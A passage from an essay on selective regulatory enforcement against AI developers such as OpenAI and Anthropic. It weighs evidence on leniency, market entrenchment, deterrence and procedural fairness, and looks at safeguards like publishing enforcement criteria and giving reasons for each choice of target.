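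Each year, regulators recorded violations at 10.9% of the facilities on the battleground side and 22.8% on the other side. The two groups of facilities might have differed in other ways, so Gulen and Myers also followed individual facilities as their state gained or lost battleground status. That comparison gave a smaller gap of 5.9 percentage points. The president's party made little difference. Almost all of the effect came from states that run the permit programme themselves under EPA oversight.

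A low violation rate could mean that regulators overlooked breaches or set easier limits. *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulations* (2024) finds that less restrictive permits explain part of the gap in violation rates. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* reports that politically connected firms get more favourable treatment from the EPA.

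Both studies found leniency towards favoured places or firms, which is different from harshness towards a famous firm. Leniency is also much harder to see. The lawsuits that ten states have brought against OpenAI are public, but if an official dropped an inquiry into a developer that employs thousands of people in a swing state, the public might never hear of it. A policy of bringing very few cases makes leniency easier to hide, because the agency can always say it had no staff to spare.

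Most state attorneys general are elected, which gives them their own reasons to prefer famous targets. *Antitrust Enforcement by State Attorneys General*, which analyses state antitrust actions from 1990 to 2008, argues that antitrust litigation became tied to the political incentives of attorneys general as enforcement shifted to the states. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 are Republicans, and six of the eight offices were on the ballot three weeks later.

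The timing shows an incentive, but not that any of them sued for that reason. Party affiliation is a poor explanation too. Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat, and so is California's, who sued OpenAI in November.

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it wanted to work with them on industry-wide policies, Bernard and Hendrix reported. This would suit OpenAI, since its rivals would share the cost and legislation usually takes years. But the argument has some merit, because a general rule would bind companies that the lawsuits leave out, and those companies would know their obligations before anyone sued them.

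### Whether rules for large firms protect them

Some critics worry about the opposite problem, that rules built around large firms will entrench them. A size threshold can discourage a challenger from growing. Suppose crossing California's $500 million revenue line adds $20 million a year in compliance costs, and a developer just below the line earns a 20% profit on additional sales. The developer would need another $100 million in annual sales to cover those costs. OpenAI is already far above the line, so the threshold doesn't discourage it from growing.

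The largest companies may also shape the rules. If the Commission learns what good testing looks like from its dialogue with OpenAI and Anthropic, it may come to expect methods that only rich companies can afford. Hospitals and insurers could then demand the same methods from small suppliers, even though the law exempts those suppliers.

A rule that covers every firm can also entrench large ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors soon after the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide policies could have a similar effect unless small firms got lighter duties.

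Lawsuits against a single company raise less of this concern, since they weaken that company's position. They are most likely to benefit its closest competitors, so a suit against OpenAI alone may help Google more than it helps any start-up.

### Does unfairness weaken the warning?

Penalties that seem arbitrary deter a company less, even if it cares nothing about fairness. A company responds to how much a violation raises its risk of a penalty, so the risk it faces when it obeys the rules matters too. If a developer that skips its safety tests has a 2% chance of a €15 million fine, its expected fine is €300,000, but skipping the tests adds less than that if the developer could also be fined after running them.

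| Chance that a careful developer pays anyway | Extra risk from skipping the tests | Expected cost of skipping them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9 points | €285,000 |
| 1.5% | 0.5 points | €75,000 |

In the second row, officials choose targets mostly by politics or fame, and the deterrent effect falls by almost three-quarters. The developer might do better to spend its money on lobbying or staying out of the news. The California court found that the measures against Anthropic had chilled speech, so making an example of a company can influence others in ways unrelated to safety.

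People may also obey less when they think the authorities act unfairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and they judged legitimacy largely by whether procedures seemed fair. Nagin and Telep's review of later research, *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), also found that perceived fairness and obedience go together, but it found little evidence that one causes the other; law-abiding people may simply think better of the police.

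The most relevant evidence on companies is a survey of 233 American firms by Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005). Most of the firms could recall a penalty against another company, and 63% said they had taken some action after learning of such cases. Thornton and colleagues concluded that these penalties largely reminded firms to check their own compliance and reassured them that competitors who cheated would not get away with it.

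A regulator that pursues only large AI developers gives small, careful firms little reassurance that their careless competitors will be punished. Even with OpenAI in court, a start-up that pays for proper testing will see a careless start-up win customers with a cheaper product, and it may decide that it can't afford to keep testing. Nobody has studied this among AI companies. The Chicago survey is only indirect evidence of how firms react to selective enforcement, because it concerned how authorities treat people in general.

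### Safeguards and what they cost

A regulator can make its choice of which companies to pursue easier to defend by publishing its criteria. These might include the severity of the harm, the number of people exposed, earlier warnings and whether the company reported the problem itself. Publishing them also makes political favours easier to spot, because outsiders can ask why the regulator has not acted against a company that meets them.

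A drawback of publishing the criteria for selecting firms, as with size thresholds in a statute, is that companies learn which of them are safe from enforcement. OSHA avoided this by not disclosing its cutoff for issuing press releases. An AI regulator could publish the factors it considers without exact cutoffs or weights, although vague factors also give officials more room for favouritism.

Detailed criteria might also lead to lawsuits. In *Heckler*, the prisoners relied on an FDA policy statement about when it would investigate. The Supreme Court found the statement too vague to bind the agency, but left open whether formal agency rules could ever give judges a standard to apply. An American agency that wants to keep its discretion would therefore describe its criteria as guidance.

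Giving reasons for each choice of target is probably the easiest safeguard, and it can strengthen deterrence. Other developers can't currently tell whether the states sued OpenAI for its conduct or its fame. If the regulator wrote a page explaining why it chose this company and which practices worried it most, they would know what to check. Officials should write it before they act. The judge in Anthropic's case gave weight to the fact that the government's memorandum came after most of its measures.

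Giving reasons for targeting a firm takes staff time and can reveal too much, and defendants will search the reasons for mistakes. In *Armstrong*, the Supreme Court worried that opening prosecutors' files would divert resources and disclose their strategy. But a regulator can explain why a target's conduct is serious without revealing how it learned of the conduct or which evidence it still lacks.

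Announcing the next targets involves the greatest trade-off of these measures. Kleiman's dynamic concentration depends on it, but naming a company before anyone has proved a violation could drive away its customers, and the company may have no chance to respond first. The California court held that the government had imposed its measures on Anthropic without first giving it the process it was due. A regulator could instead announce a type of conduct, such as weak age checks in companion chatbots, and give companies six months to fix it.

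Developers outside the announced area could still exploit the policy, as drivers in Rajasthan did with fixed checkpoints. The agency could reserve some cases for these firms. Suppose it brings ten cases a year, eight from its announced priority and two chosen by lottery from the 2,000 remaining firms. Each of those firms then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being investigated. With €1 million at stake, that adds only €1,000 to the expected cost of a violation, so the lottery would improve fairness more than deterrence. Choosing the two cases from complaints about serious harm would put more pressure on the worst small firms, but the agency would again have to explain its choice.
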